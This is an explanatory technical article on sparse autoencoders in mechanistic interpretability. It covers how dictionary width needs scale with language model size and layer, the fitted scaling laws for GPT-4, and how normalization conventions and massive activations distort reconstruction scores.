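# How many sparse autoencoder latents larger language models and different layers need

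## What a sparse autoencoder does and what "needing more latents" means

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to break down the internal activity of a larger one. Its input is an activation, the list of numbers that a language model computes at some point inside itself for each token (a word or piece of a word). It approximates that list as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that a single direction will correspond to something a person can name, such as French text or a passage in quotation marks, unlike a single neuron, which often responds to several unrelated things. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks.

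Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, and whoever trains the autoencoder chooses how many there are. Some published dictionaries have tens of thousands, and one has 34 million. How this number should grow with the size of the language model under study (the subject model), and whether it should differ between layers, depends first on what it means for a model to "need" latents.

### The residual stream and superposition

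Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two parts each. The attention part moves information between token positions. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to what was there before. With h₀ for the vector that represents the token at the start and hₗ for the vector at one position after layer l, and leaving out some rescaling steps:

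h′ = hₗ₋₁ + Attention(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention also uses the vectors at other positions, which the notation leaves out. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. But a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so after 25 layers, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1.

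A space of d dimensions holds at most d directions at right angles to one another. The superposition hypothesis is that models store more than d features by letting their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two features share one number. The first feature adds 1 to the number and the second subtracts 1. Keeping only positive values recovers the first feature, and flipping the sign before doing so recovers the second. The scheme fails only when both features are present, because they cancel to zero, as if neither were there. If each feature appears independently on 1% of tokens, this happens on one token in ten thousand.

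Three features can similarly fit into two dimensions, as arrows 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active, it produces negative values along the other two arrows, and setting negative values to zero removes this interference. But if all three are active at equal strength, the arrows sum to zero, which is the same result as when no feature is active. Overlap therefore causes little error as long as few features are active at once.

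Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things can arise even when features do not outnumber neurons, so finding such neurons does not confirm the hypothesis. If it is right, a complete dictionary must have more entries than the activation has dimensions, but the hypothesis does not specify how many more.

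### Encoder, decoder and dictionary size

Let x be an activation with d numbers in it, and let the dictionary have n latents. The autoencoder computes

z = σ(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder matrix E and the offsets b and c turn the activation into n scores, and the activation function σ sets most of them to zero. The result, z, lists the strength of each latent. The decoder matrix D has n columns, one direction per latent, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active latents' directions, each scaled by its latent's strength. Training adjusts these parameters, often over billions of tokens, to bring x̂ close to x.

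Most published sparse autoencoders enforce sparsity in one of three ways. ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative scores to zero and adds a penalty to the training loss proportional to the sum of the strengths, which drives weak latents to zero but also shrinks strong ones. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) uses TopK, which keeps the k largest scores and discards the rest. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) uses JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets any score below it to zero.

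The number of latents active on a token, averaged over tokens, is L0. With TopK, the researcher sets this number, called k, in advance. The total number of latents, n, is the width, and the width divided by the activation dimension d is the expansion factor. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries at 8 and 32 times the dimension of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, or about 32,000 and 128,000 latents. Dictionaries of the same width can have different expansion factors on different models. A dictionary of about 16,400 latents has an expansion factor of 7.1 on the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 and 4.6 on the 9-billion version, whose activations have more dimensions. Holding the expansion factor constant therefore gives the larger model more latents.

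The researcher chooses the width, which is not a count of the features in the model. Lieberum and colleagues released more than 30 million latents across the layers of Gemma 2 and warned that many probably overlap.

Some latents stop firing during training and contribute nothing afterwards. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their latents died. To reduce this, they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a second loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed. These changes cut the dead share to 7% in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents. They note that a 34-million-latent dictionary trained by the AI company Anthropic had only 12 million live latents. Their own autoencoder therefore had more live latents, roughly 15 million, despite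 being about half the size.

### Measuring the error

The simplest measure of reconstruction quality is the mean squared error, which is the squared distance between x and x̂ averaged over tokens. It is hard to compare across models or layers, because activations may be larger in one than in another. Researchers usually correct for this by dividing it by the error from always predicting the average activation. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one no better than predicting the average.

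As a toy example, suppose that activations have two dimensions and the data set has four tokens, at (5, 1), (1, 1), (3, 3) and (3, −1). Their mean is (3, 1), and each token is at distance 2 from it, so always guessing the mean gives a mean squared error of 4. Fix the offset b at the mean, allow one active latent per token, and give the dictionary three latents that point right, up and down. The autoencoder can then reconstruct three of the tokens exactly. The token at (1, 1) is to the left of the mean, where no latent points, and strengths cannot be negative, so its reconstruction is the mean, with a squared error of 4. The average error over the four tokens is 1, so the FVU is 1/4. A fourth latent pointing left would reduce it to 0. With two latents the best possible FVU is 0.5, and with one it is 0.75.

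Many papers instead report explained variance, which is one minus the FVU, though under some formulas, such as the one in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), this holds exactly only if the errors average to zero. Papers also differ in what they subtract and what they divide by. He and colleagues, for example, subtract no mean. A bad reconstruction can still get a good score. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside the single most variable direction.

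### The requirement

In the toy case, the autoencoder needs three latents to reach an FVU of 0.3 with one active latent. For real models, the number of latents needed is likewise the smallest width that reaches a target FVU at a stated L0, for a stated layer, data set and training budget.

A width means very little without an L0, because reconstruction gets easier as more latents are allowed to fire at once, and becomes trivial as that number, k, approaches the dimension of the activation. The text also matters, because Gao and colleagues found tokens later in a passage harder to reconstruct. They worked with passages of 64 tokens, whereas Lieberum and colleagues evaluated on sequences of 1,024.

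The number of latents a model appears to need also depends on the training budget, because a wider dictionary takes longer to train properly. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed before the error stopped falling grew roughly as width to the power 0.6 on the small model GPT-2 and 0.65 on GPT-4. At those rates, a 64-fold increase in width requires 12 to 15 times as many tokens. The Gemma Scope dictionaries span about that range, from about 16,400 latents to about a million, but their training budget rises only fourfold, from 4 billion tokens to 16 billion. The exponents come from other models and another type of autoencoder, so they may not carry over. If they do, the widest Gemma Scope dictionaries are the least fully trained, and their errors overstate how much width the model needs.

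The number of latents needed for the same model and layer can also depend on the training method. In the OpenAI experiments with 128 active latents, error fell faster with width for TopK autoencoders than for ReLU autoencoders.

### Solving for width

Nobody trains a dictionary at every possible width. Researchers train a handful, fit a curve to the errors and read the requirement off the curve. The usual form, which *The Geometric Wall* (2026) applies layer by layer and which OpenAI fitted to GPT-4 with constants that depend on k, is a power law with a floor:

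FVU(n) = A · n^(−α) + B

Here −α is the scaling exponent; the closer it is to zero, the less extra latents help. B is the error floor, the value that the curve approaches as n grows. To find the width for a target T, subtract the floor and invert:

n = (A / (T − B))^(1/α)

With invented values A = 2, α = 0.25 and B = 0.10, a target of 0.20 requires the first term to equal 0.10, so n^0.25 must be 20 and n must be 20⁴, or 160,000. A target of 0.15 requires the first term to equal 0.05. Halving the gap between the target and the floor B multiplies the required width by 2⁴, or 16, to 2.56 million. No finite width reaches a target of 0.10 or less, because the first term is always positive.

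The table compares this invented model with two others, one with a flatter exponent and one with a higher floor. Each model's A is set so that its FVU is 0.30 at 10,000 latents.

| Target FVU | Exponent −0.25, floor 0.10 | Exponent −0.20, floor 0.10 | Exponent −0.25, floor 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.20 | 160,000 | 320,000 | 348,000 |
| 0.15 | 2.56 million | 10.24 million | 52.2 million |
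| 0.12 | 100 million | 1 billion | no width suffices |

A researcher who trained only the 10,000-latent dictionaries would conclude that the three models need the same number of latents. The second model needs twice as many latents as the first at a target of 0.20, four times as many at 0.15, and ten times as many at 0.12, so any such ratio should be reported with its target. Uncertainty in the fit also makes the ratio uncertain, especially near the floor, where a small error in B changes it greatly.

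Whether real floors exist is less clear than the algebra suggests. *The Geometric Wall* defines B as variance that no dictionary can capture at a given L0, but a fitted curve cannot establish that such a limit exists. Gao and colleagues at first expected no floor, because an arbitrarily large autoencoder can reproduce its input perfectly, but they added one because it made the fits substantially better. They suspect that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, perhaps including noise. On synthetic random noise with 768 dimensions they measured an exponent of −0.04, against about −0.26 for GPT-2 activations of a similar size. Halving the error takes about 14 times the width at −0.26 and more than 30 million times at −0.04. A component that falls so slowly would look like a floor at any trainable width, so "no width suffices" is best read as "no width anywhere near the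 measured range".

### Why low error is not the goal

Gao and colleagues describe in a footnote a theoretical autoencoder with zero reconstruction error. Its dictionary is infinitely wide, only one latent is active per token, and the latents densely fill the activation space, so every activation has its own latent. This is an argument against a true floor on the error, but the autoencoder would be useless. It would be a lookup table that doesn't break activations into parts, so it wouldn't show that two activations both involve French.

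Finite dictionaries have the same problem to a lesser degree. The choice of which k of the n latents fire carries information about the activation, and doubling n at a fixed small k adds about k bits to that choice, whether or not the new latents mean anything. This is why the OpenAI researchers consider it unfair to compare raw error across widths. Raising k too far causes a different problem. On GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, autoencoders with k = 512 learned many latents that fired much of the time and were noticeably harder to interpret.

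Lower error can even come with worse latents. In a fault called absorption, a latent for a general property fails to fire on certain tokens because a more specific latent fires in its place. Shi and colleagues report on the Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains nested portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own. On Gemma 2 2B, it cut one measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 at equal sparsity, but it explained two percentage points less variance and so looks worse if judged by FVU alone.

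Still, adding latents seems to improve more than the score. In the OpenAI tests, dictionaries with more latents generally did better at recovering known features from a set of 61 classification tasks, had activation patterns that were easier to explain, and did less damage to the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activation.

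## OpenAI's controlled comparison across the GPT-4 family

The most direct evidence that larger models need more latents comes from a single OpenAI experiment. Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on language models of increasing size, including GPT-4, that all shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. They fixed the number of active latents at 32 per token and varied the total number of latents. Larger language models needed more latents to reach the same error. Their scaling exponents were also worse, so the gap widens as the target error falls.

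### The setup

Models from different developers differ in training data, vocabulary and architecture as well as size, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size. OpenAI's series avoids most of this problem. The researchers read each model's residual stream five sixths of the way through its layers. They expected to find many features near the end, but wanted a layer that was not already specialized for predicting the next token. In early tests on GPT-2 small, autoencoders for the last layer were qualitatively worse than those for layer 8.

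Before training, OpenAI rescaled every activation vector to length 1, because otherwise a few tokens can dominate the error. In most layers of GPT-2 small, the vector at the first position of a passage is more than ten times as long as the others. Without rescaling, the same relative error there would count more than a hundred times as much.

Gao and colleagues list their use of 64-token passages as a limitation, because GPT-4's most interesting behavior may not appear in passages that short. If large models benefit more from long context than small ones do, longer passages could widen the gap between them.

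### What OpenAI disclosed about the series

OpenAI plotted error against the number of autoencoder latents for each subject model, with the latent axis labeled at 10,000 and 100,000. Color shows each model's pretraining compute on a scale from one millionth to 1. The unit is presumably GPT-4's pretraining compute, which the researchers use elsewhere in the paper.

OpenAI gave no parameter counts or activation dimensions for the series, and the only fitted exponent is for GPT-4 itself, from a separate experiment. The text describes the result in one sentence, and the ICLR 2025 version adds no numbers to it. The text therefore supports the direction of the effect, but it can't be used to calculate how many more latents a model ten times larger needs.

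The range of model sizes can be guessed from pretraining compute, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. If OpenAI increased both in equal proportion, a millionfold range in compute means a thousandfold range in parameters. If the models' width and depth also grew in proportion, the number of parameters grew as the cube of the activation dimension, which would have grown about tenfold across the series. Either assumption could be wrong.

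### The joint law for GPT-4

For GPT-4, OpenAI varied the number of active latents, k, as well as the width, n. The researchers trained these autoencoders until the error stopped falling and fitted one formula to the results:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k log k + β_n log n + γ log k log n) + exp(ζ + η log k)

L is the FVU, and the fitted constants are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. In this formula, α is an offset, not the scaling exponent.

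For any fixed k, the formula reduces to a power law with a floor. The exponent on n is β_n + γ log k, the multiplier in front is exp(α + β_k log k), and the second term, which doesn't involve n, is the floor. With k = 32, log k is 3.466, so:

exponent = −0.017 − 0.042 × 3.466 = −0.1626

multiplier = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 × 3.466) = 1.49

floor = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × 3.466) = 0.199

FVU(n) = 1.49 · n^(−0.1626) + 0.199

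With 131,072 latents the first term is 0.22, which gives a predicted FVU of 0.42. The prediction falls to 0.36 at 1 million latents and 0.30 at 16 million. Increasing the width 128-fold therefore lowers the predicted FVU by only 0.12, and the floor accounts for two thirds of what remains.

OpenAI's plot of the joint fit allows a rough check of these values. It has labels at 10,000 and 100,000 latents and at errors of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. For k = 32, the formula gives errors of 0.53 at 10,000 latents and 0.43 at 100,000, well inside that range. The check also confirms that the formula uses natural logarithms, because base-10 logarithms would give an error of 0.84 at 100,000 latents. The predictions for 1 million and 16 million latents extrapolate beyond the plotted widths.

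Halving the error above the floor takes 2^(1/0.1626), or about 71, times as many latents. Because of rounding in the published constants alone, the factor could be anywhere from 67 to 75. If a smaller model reached an FVU of 0.30 with 100,000 latents, GPT-4 would need about 160 times as many, or 16 million, to match it. To reach an FVU of 0.25, GPT-4 would need about a billion.

The floor is less certain than the formula makes it look. In another experiment on GPT-4, OpenAI looked for the lowest error at each training budget, without waiting for the autoencoders to converge. With C as the compute spent, measured as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining, the best fit was:

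L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 · C^(−0.084)

An unlimited training budget would allow unlimited width, so the two fits should have the same floor if both used the same k. But one fit has a floor of 0.09, while the joint law's floor is 0.199 at k = 32 and still 0.157 at k = 512, so at least one of the extrapolations must be wrong. The difference matters a lot for demanding targets, because under the joint law no number of latents brings GPT-4's FVU below 0.199 at k = 32, whereas a floor of 0.09 would allow much lower values.

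### Tokens to convergence

The joint law describes autoencoders trained to convergence. In one sweep over widths from 2,048 to 65,536 latents and several learning rates, Gao and colleagues needed between 0.6 billion and 7.9 billion tokens to get there. The number of tokens needed grows with the number of latents, n, as n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4, but the difference between these rates may not be meaningful. The researchers describe the individual fits as noisy, especially for GPT-4, because they tested only a coarse set of learning rates, and the learning rate affects how many tokens are needed.

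These exponents mean that total computation grows faster than the number of latents, n. The encoder scores every latent on every token, so the computation per token grows roughly in proportion to n. The number of tokens to process grows as n^0.65, so total computation grows as n^1.65. The 71-fold increase in width that halves GPT-4's error above the floor would therefore take about 1,100 times as much computation.

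OpenAI did not have enough compute to train its 16-million-latent autoencoder to convergence, so it stopped at 40 billion tokens and left the autoencoder out of the series of converged runs. The number of tokens needed grows as n^0.65, so the 256-fold increase from 65,536 latents to 16 million multiplies it by about 37. Even if the 65,536-latent autoencoder needs only 2 billion tokens, the larger one needs more than 70 billion. The prediction of 0.30 at 16 million latents is therefore for a converged autoencoder that OpenAI never trained.

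As Gao and colleagues point out, the token law must stop holding at some width. With k fixed, the average latent fires on a fraction k/n of the tokens. If the number of training tokens grows only as n^0.65, the number of times the average latent fires during training shrinks as n^(−0.35), falling to about a seventh over the same 256-fold increase in width. At some point this must be too few examples to learn a direction from, and the number of tokens will have to grow at least as fast as the width.

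The number of training tokens needed may also depend on whether they are new. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) treats the number of distinct activations and the total number of training presentations as separate variables, because repeating an activation helps less each time. OpenAI's exponents are based on token counts that don't separate new activations from repeated ones. A team that reuses a limited store of activations could therefore need more presentations than n^0.65 implies.

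### GPT-2 small's steeper exponent

For GPT-2 small, the exponent of about −0.26 means that halving the error takes 14 times as many latents, compared with 71 times as many to halve GPT-4's error above its floor. The difference fits the pattern in the GPT-4 series, but it is weak evidence for that pattern because the two exponents may not measure the same thing.

Gao and colleagues mention the −0.26 exponent only in an appendix, and they state neither which k it is based on nor whether the fit included a floor. Elsewhere they present power laws for GPT-2 small averaged over several values of k. If −0.26 is such an average, it should be compared with GPT-4's exponent averaged in the same way. The joint law gives an average of −0.22 over k = 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512, which would remove most of the gap.

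Leaving the floor out of the fit would have the opposite effect. *The Geometric Wall* explains that when the real curve levels off, a power law without a floor gives an exponent too close to zero. GPT-4's law at k = 32 shows the size of this effect. Between 10,000 and 100,000 latents, the total error falls from 0.53 to 0.43, which a fit without a floor would describe with an exponent of about −0.09 instead of −0.16. If OpenAI fitted GPT-2 small without a floor and at k = 32, its exponent of −0.26 should be compared with −0.09 rather than −0.16, which makes the gap wider.

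The layers differ too. For GPT-2 small, the researchers used layer 8 of 12, which they describe as three quarters of the way through. That is correct if they number the layers from zero, making layer 8 the ninth. For the GPT-4 series, they used a point five sixths of the way through. The error in GPT-2 small changes with the layer, so depth could explain some of the difference between it and the GPT-4 series. GPT-2 small is also not part of that series, so a difference in exponents could reflect its older design or training data.

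### The effect of keeping k at 32

The main objection to the GPT-4 series is that k, the number of latents active at once, stayed at 32 for every model. A larger model's activations have more dimensions and may combine more features at once. If, for example, a small model's activation mixes 40 features and GPT-4's mixes 200, 32 latents can cover most of the first mix but only a fraction of the second. A wider dictionary can partly compensate because it has room for latents that each represent a common combination of features. But covering combinations takes many latents, since 1,000 features form about 500,000 pairs. In this scenario, GPT-4 mainly needs more active latents, but because k is fixed, the need appears in the results as a need for more total latents.

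As k rises in the joint law, the exponent gets steeper because γ is negative, and the floor gets lower because η is negative.

| Active latents (k) | Exponent | Floor | Increase in width that halves the error above the floor | Latents needed for an FVU of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | −0.16 | 0.199 | 71 times | 16 million |
| 64 | −0.19 | 0.188 | 37 times | 1.9 million |
| 128 | −0.22 | 0.177 | 23 times | 410,000 |
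| 256 | −0.25 | 0.167 | 16 times | 140,000 |
| 512 | −0.28 | 0.157 | 12 times | 60,000 |

Increasing the number of active latents (k) from 32 to 128 cuts the autoencoder width that GPT-4 needs for an FVU of 0.30 by a factor of 38. The absolute numbers are rough, since rounding in the constants could change the 16 million by a factor of up to about 1.6, but the effect of k would remain large under any plausible correction.

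If the activation dimension did grow tenfold across the series, 32 active latents were a tenth as large a share of it for GPT-4 as for the smallest model. Keeping the share constant would mean raising k to 320 for GPT-4. The law then gives an exponent of −0.26, and the width needed for an FVU of 0.30 drops to about 100,000. That exponent exactly matches GPT-2 small's, probably by coincidence, given the guesses involved. Still, the calculation shows that the fixed k could account for much of GPT-4's worse exponent.

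A difference in the number of features per token could also explain little of the improvement in the table. A higher k makes reconstruction easier for any model, so part of the improvement would occur even if GPT-4's activations contained no more features per token than a small model's. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how the smaller models respond to k, but OpenAI published a joint law only for GPT-4. Testing existing autoencoders with a larger k wouldn't work, because when Gao and colleagues tried this, the error fell slightly just above the value of k used in training and then rose substantially. A proper test would need new autoencoders trained with several values of k at each model size.

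There is also a case for keeping k fixed, since a description with 320 parts is harder to read than one with 32. Someone who can only work with 32 active latents per token needs a much wider dictionary for GPT-4 than for its smaller relatives, whatever the reason. But 32 is not a special value. In a forum discussion of the paper, Gao and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't yet know exactly how to set k for the best interpretability. In their tests on GPT-2 small, raising k made latents harder to explain with simple token patterns, but up to a point it also improved the recovery of known features.

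The result from the GPT-4 series is therefore solid evidence about k = 32, but much weaker evidence about how many features a larger model has.

### Later measurements on open models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the experiment. A replication would need a family of models with the same design, autoencoders of several widths for each model, the same k or a deliberate rule for changing it, and enough training for every autoencoder to converge. *The Geometric Wall* fits scaling curves to two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, but analyzes each model separately. The autoencoder widths available at every layer also differ between the two models. They range from about 16,000 to 65,000 latents for the smaller model and from about 16,000 to 128,000 for the larger.

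*Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025) compares three published autoencoders, for Pythia 70M, GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and finds that error falls as the subject model gets larger. This seems to contradict OpenAI's result, but the comparison reveals little about the effect of model size because the autoencoders also differ in sparsity and in the relative depth of the layer they were trained on. The share of latents active on a token was more than a hundred times higher for the largest model (about 0.03%) than for the smallest (about 0.00026%), and the paper itself attributes the fall in error to sparsity.

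Pythia is a better test bed because its open models share a design and training data. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with k = 32 as in the OpenAI experiment. But they set the width at 64 times the activation dimension, so larger models got more latents, and they varied the width only on Pythia 160M. We therefore can't tell from their results how many latents each model size needs to reach a given error.

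Their main finding, however, came from autoencoders trained on Pythia models whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, the reconstruction scores were similar to those for the trained models. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a similar test on Pythia 70M. Autoencoders explained 75% of the variance on average for the trained model and 71% for one with random parameters except in its embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. So a network that has learned only its embeddings can be about as hard to reconstruct as a fully trained one. OpenAI reported no such control for the GPT-4 series, and some of the extra latents that larger models need may reflect the size and structure of their activation space rather than more learned concepts.

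The February 2026 research log *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* describes a small experiment with TopK autoencoders for Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million and 410 million parameters. Each autoencoder had 32 times as many latents as the activation had dimensions. With k fixed at 32, the FVU in the middle layers fell from 0.109 for the smallest model to 0.026 for the largest, the reverse of OpenAI's result. The largest model's autoencoder had twice as many latents as the smallest model's, but dividing the error by the variance also lowered its FVU. At k = 8, where the log gives a full breakdown, the largest model's squared error was 3.7 times that of the smallest, but its variance was 18 times as large, so its FVU was lower even though its reconstruction was worse.

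The log therefore also records how much the model's prediction loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. To keep that rise to 10% in a middle layer, the 70-million-parameter model needed about 117 active latents and the 410-million-parameter model about 188. In an early layer the figures were 62 and 107. The larger model's activations have twice as many dimensions, but it needed only 1.6 to 1.7 times as many active latents. If the same held for the GPT-4 series, a fixed k would put the larger models at a disadvantage, but a smaller one than if the k they needed grew in proportion to the dimension.

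These numbers may change with more training, because each autoencoder was trained on only 10 million tokens, far below the billions that OpenAI needed for convergence. When the log's author retrained the middle-layer autoencoders at k = 32 on 100 million tokens, the increase in loss caused by the reconstruction fell from 27% to 10% for the smaller model and from 29% to 8% for the larger, reversing their ranking. The author did not repeat the full comparison across values of k with the larger budget, so the larger model's apparent need for more active latents could also come from undertraining.

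## How normalization and very large activations distort reconstruction scores

A model whose activations vary more can get a lower FVU even when its reconstruction is worse, as in the Pythia log. How much this matters depends on the FVU formula, which differs between the main suites, and on a few very large activations that many language models produce.

### Three conventions

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI subtract the mean of each activation vector's coordinates from that vector, then scale the result to length 1. They compute the FVU on these normalized vectors, not on the original activations.

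For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues multiply all activations at a given point in the model by one constant, chosen so that the average squared length is 1. This helps training but doesn't change the FVU, because it scales the error and the variance by the same factor. Long vectors therefore still count for more than short ones. To compute the FVU, they compare the autoencoder's error with the error from always predicting the data set mean, leaving out tokens that mark the start or end of a text.

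Llama Scope also uses one constant per location. But its printed formula for explained variance, 1 − ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖², divides by the squared length of the activation without subtracting a mean. If all activations share a large average component, the denominator grows and the score improves.

Suppose a layer produces the activations A = (2, −2, 0) and B = (6, 6, 0) for two tokens. An autoencoder reconstructs B exactly but returns (2, −2, 2) for A, so the squared error is 4 on A and 0 on B.

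- With Gemma Scope's convention, the mean is (4, 2, 0) and each token is at a squared distance of 20 from it. The FVU is 4/40, or 0.10.
- With Llama Scope's formula, summed over both tokens, the squared lengths are 8 and 72. The unexplained share is 4/80, or 0.05.
- With OpenAI's convention, A is already centered and B becomes (2, 2, −4). Scaled to length 1, the two vectors are at right angles, and each is at a squared distance of 0.5 from their mean. The same scaling turns the error on A into 4/8, or 0.5. The FVU is 0.5/1, or 0.50.

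The same reconstruction therefore gets a score of 0.05, 0.10 or 0.50. OpenAI's score is the highest because normalization gives the short, badly reconstructed activation vector as much weight as the long one.

The order of averaging also affects the score. The Llama Scope formula is for a single activation, and taking the ratio for each token before averaging gives 0.25 instead of 0.05. The field has not settled on a standard since. *ScopeSAE* (2026), a method that trains one autoencoder on activations from several layers, normalizes each token by the mean and standard deviation of its coordinates and divides each token's error by that token's squared length. This also gives 0.25 in the example.

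### Massive activations

Real activations can be far more uneven than those in the example. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found single values thousands of times larger than the typical value. They call a value massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In one Llama 2 7B layer, the largest value was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. At most four of the some 40,000 values in that layer were massive. The massive values always appeared in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first period or line break. In Llama 2 13B they appeared only at the first token, and in Mixtral they also appeared at words such as "and" and "of".

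The values barely depend on the text, but the model relies on them. Setting the four values in Llama 2 7B to zero cut its average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%, while setting them to their averages changed almost nothing. They seem to work as constants that the model stores at tokens with little meaning.

One use for such a constant is in attention. Each attention head's weights over the current and earlier tokens add up to 1. In many models, heads put most of this weight on the first token, whatever it is, which researchers call an attention sink. The sink passes on almost no information, so attending to it lets a head add very little to the residual stream.

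Each attention or MLP block first rescales its input to a standard length. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a few coordinates are huge, known as massive activations, they are nearly all that remains after rescaling, so the block receives almost the same vector every time. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in the second layer adds these massive activations, and the MLP in layer 31 of 32 cancels them. They persist in between because the residual stream is a running sum.

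Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed massive activations by changing the normalization inside the model, and the attention sinks remained. They found that neither phenomenon was necessary for good language modeling. Two models of similar size and ability could therefore differ greatly in their massive activations, and hence in their FVU, because they use different normalization.

A single long vector can dominate the variance. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the share of the total squared length that lies along one direction. In its simplest form, the bound is the long vector's squared length divided by the sum of all the squared lengths. In a passage of 128 tokens where the first vector has length 100 and the others have length 1, the bound is 10,000/10,127, or 98.7%. If the first vector has length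 10, the bound is 44%. The proof is for activations without the mean subtracted, but subtracting it changes little in this example because only one of the 128 vectors is long.

### Separating PC1 from the rest

Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan measured this effect in ten open models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026). In the middle layers, the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most, accounted for between 70% of the variance (Gemma 2 9B) and 99.9% (Qwen-2.5-7B). They split the FVU into a part along PC1 and a part for "content", their term for everything else.

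Let V be the total variance and w₁ the share of it along PC1. The reconstruction error at each token has a component along PC1 and a component at right angles to it, so by Pythagoras the squared error is the sum of the two squared components. Let E₁ and E₂ be the averages of these over all tokens. Then

FVU_total = (E₁ + E₂) / V

The variance along PC1 is w₁V and the variance elsewhere is (1 − w₁)V. The FVU of each part is its error divided by its own variance, so E₁ = w₁V · FVU_PC1 and E₂ = (1 − w₁)V · FVU_content. Substituting gives

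FVU_total = w₁ · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) · FVU_content

A dictionary can usually reconstruct one dominant direction almost perfectly. If FVU_PC1 is close to zero, the first term vanishes and

FVU_content / FVU_total ≈ 1 / (1 − w₁)

For the autoencoders that Delisle and Tan trained, this approximation was accurate to within 0.2%.

Under this formula, two layers can rank one way by total FVU, the usual score, and the other way by content FVU. If one layer has w₁ = 0.9 and a content FVU of 0.30, its total FVU is about 0.1 × 0.30, or 0.03. If another has w₁ = 0.1 and a content FVU of 0.20, its total FVU is about 0.9 × 0.20, or 0.18. The first layer's total FVU is a sixth of the second's, even though its FVU outside PC1 is 1.5 times as high.

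This also distorts the number of latents a layer seems to need. Two latents that point in opposite directions along PC1 can reconstruct that component exactly, with only one of them active at a time. In the layer with w₁ = 0.9, those two latents alone bring the total FVU down to 0.10. The other layer cannot reach 0.10 until its dictionary captures most of the content.

Something similar happens in real models. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders with 64 active latents and four times as many total latents as activation dimensions. From the 70-million-parameter Pythia model to the 1.4-billion-parameter one, total FVU fell from 0.020 to 0.009, while content FVU rose from 0.11 to 0.23.

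Differences between layers can be just as large. The table gives PC1's share at several layers of Pythia-160M (numbered from zero) and what the total FVU would be if a dictionary left exactly 20% of the content variance unexplained at every layer.

| Layer | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU if content FVU is 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 59% | 0.08 |
| 4 | 93% | 0.013 |
| 8 | 87% | 0.025 |
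| 10 | 45% | 0.11 |
| 11 | 64% | 0.07 |

In versions of the model with random parameters, PC1 explained only about 4 to 5% of the variance at every layer, so the pattern arises in training.

### The Qwen-2.5-7B case

Qwen-2.5-7B is the most extreme of the ten models. PC1 holds 99.89% of the variance in its middle layer, so two latents could in principle explain that much. The dictionaries have 14,336 latents and explain 99.96%. The other latents therefore add only 0.07 percentage points to the score, although they reconstruct two thirds of the content variance. The content FVU is about 890 times the total FVU.

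PC1 also takes up latents that could have represented something else. On the tokens with very long vectors, about 63 of the 64 active latents pointed at least slightly along PC1, and on ordinary tokens about 27 did. Delisle and Tan therefore removed PC1 from the activations, trained other autoencoders on what remained, and added PC1 back to the reconstructions. With the same width and number of active latents, the content FVU fell from 0.33 to 0.22, so some of Qwen's apparent need for more latents came from how the autoencoder handled PC1. In the other models the improvement was under 5%.

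The absolute errors in these experiments may be too high because the autoencoders trained repeatedly on the same 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, while the released suites trained on billions of tokens.

### Released dictionaries

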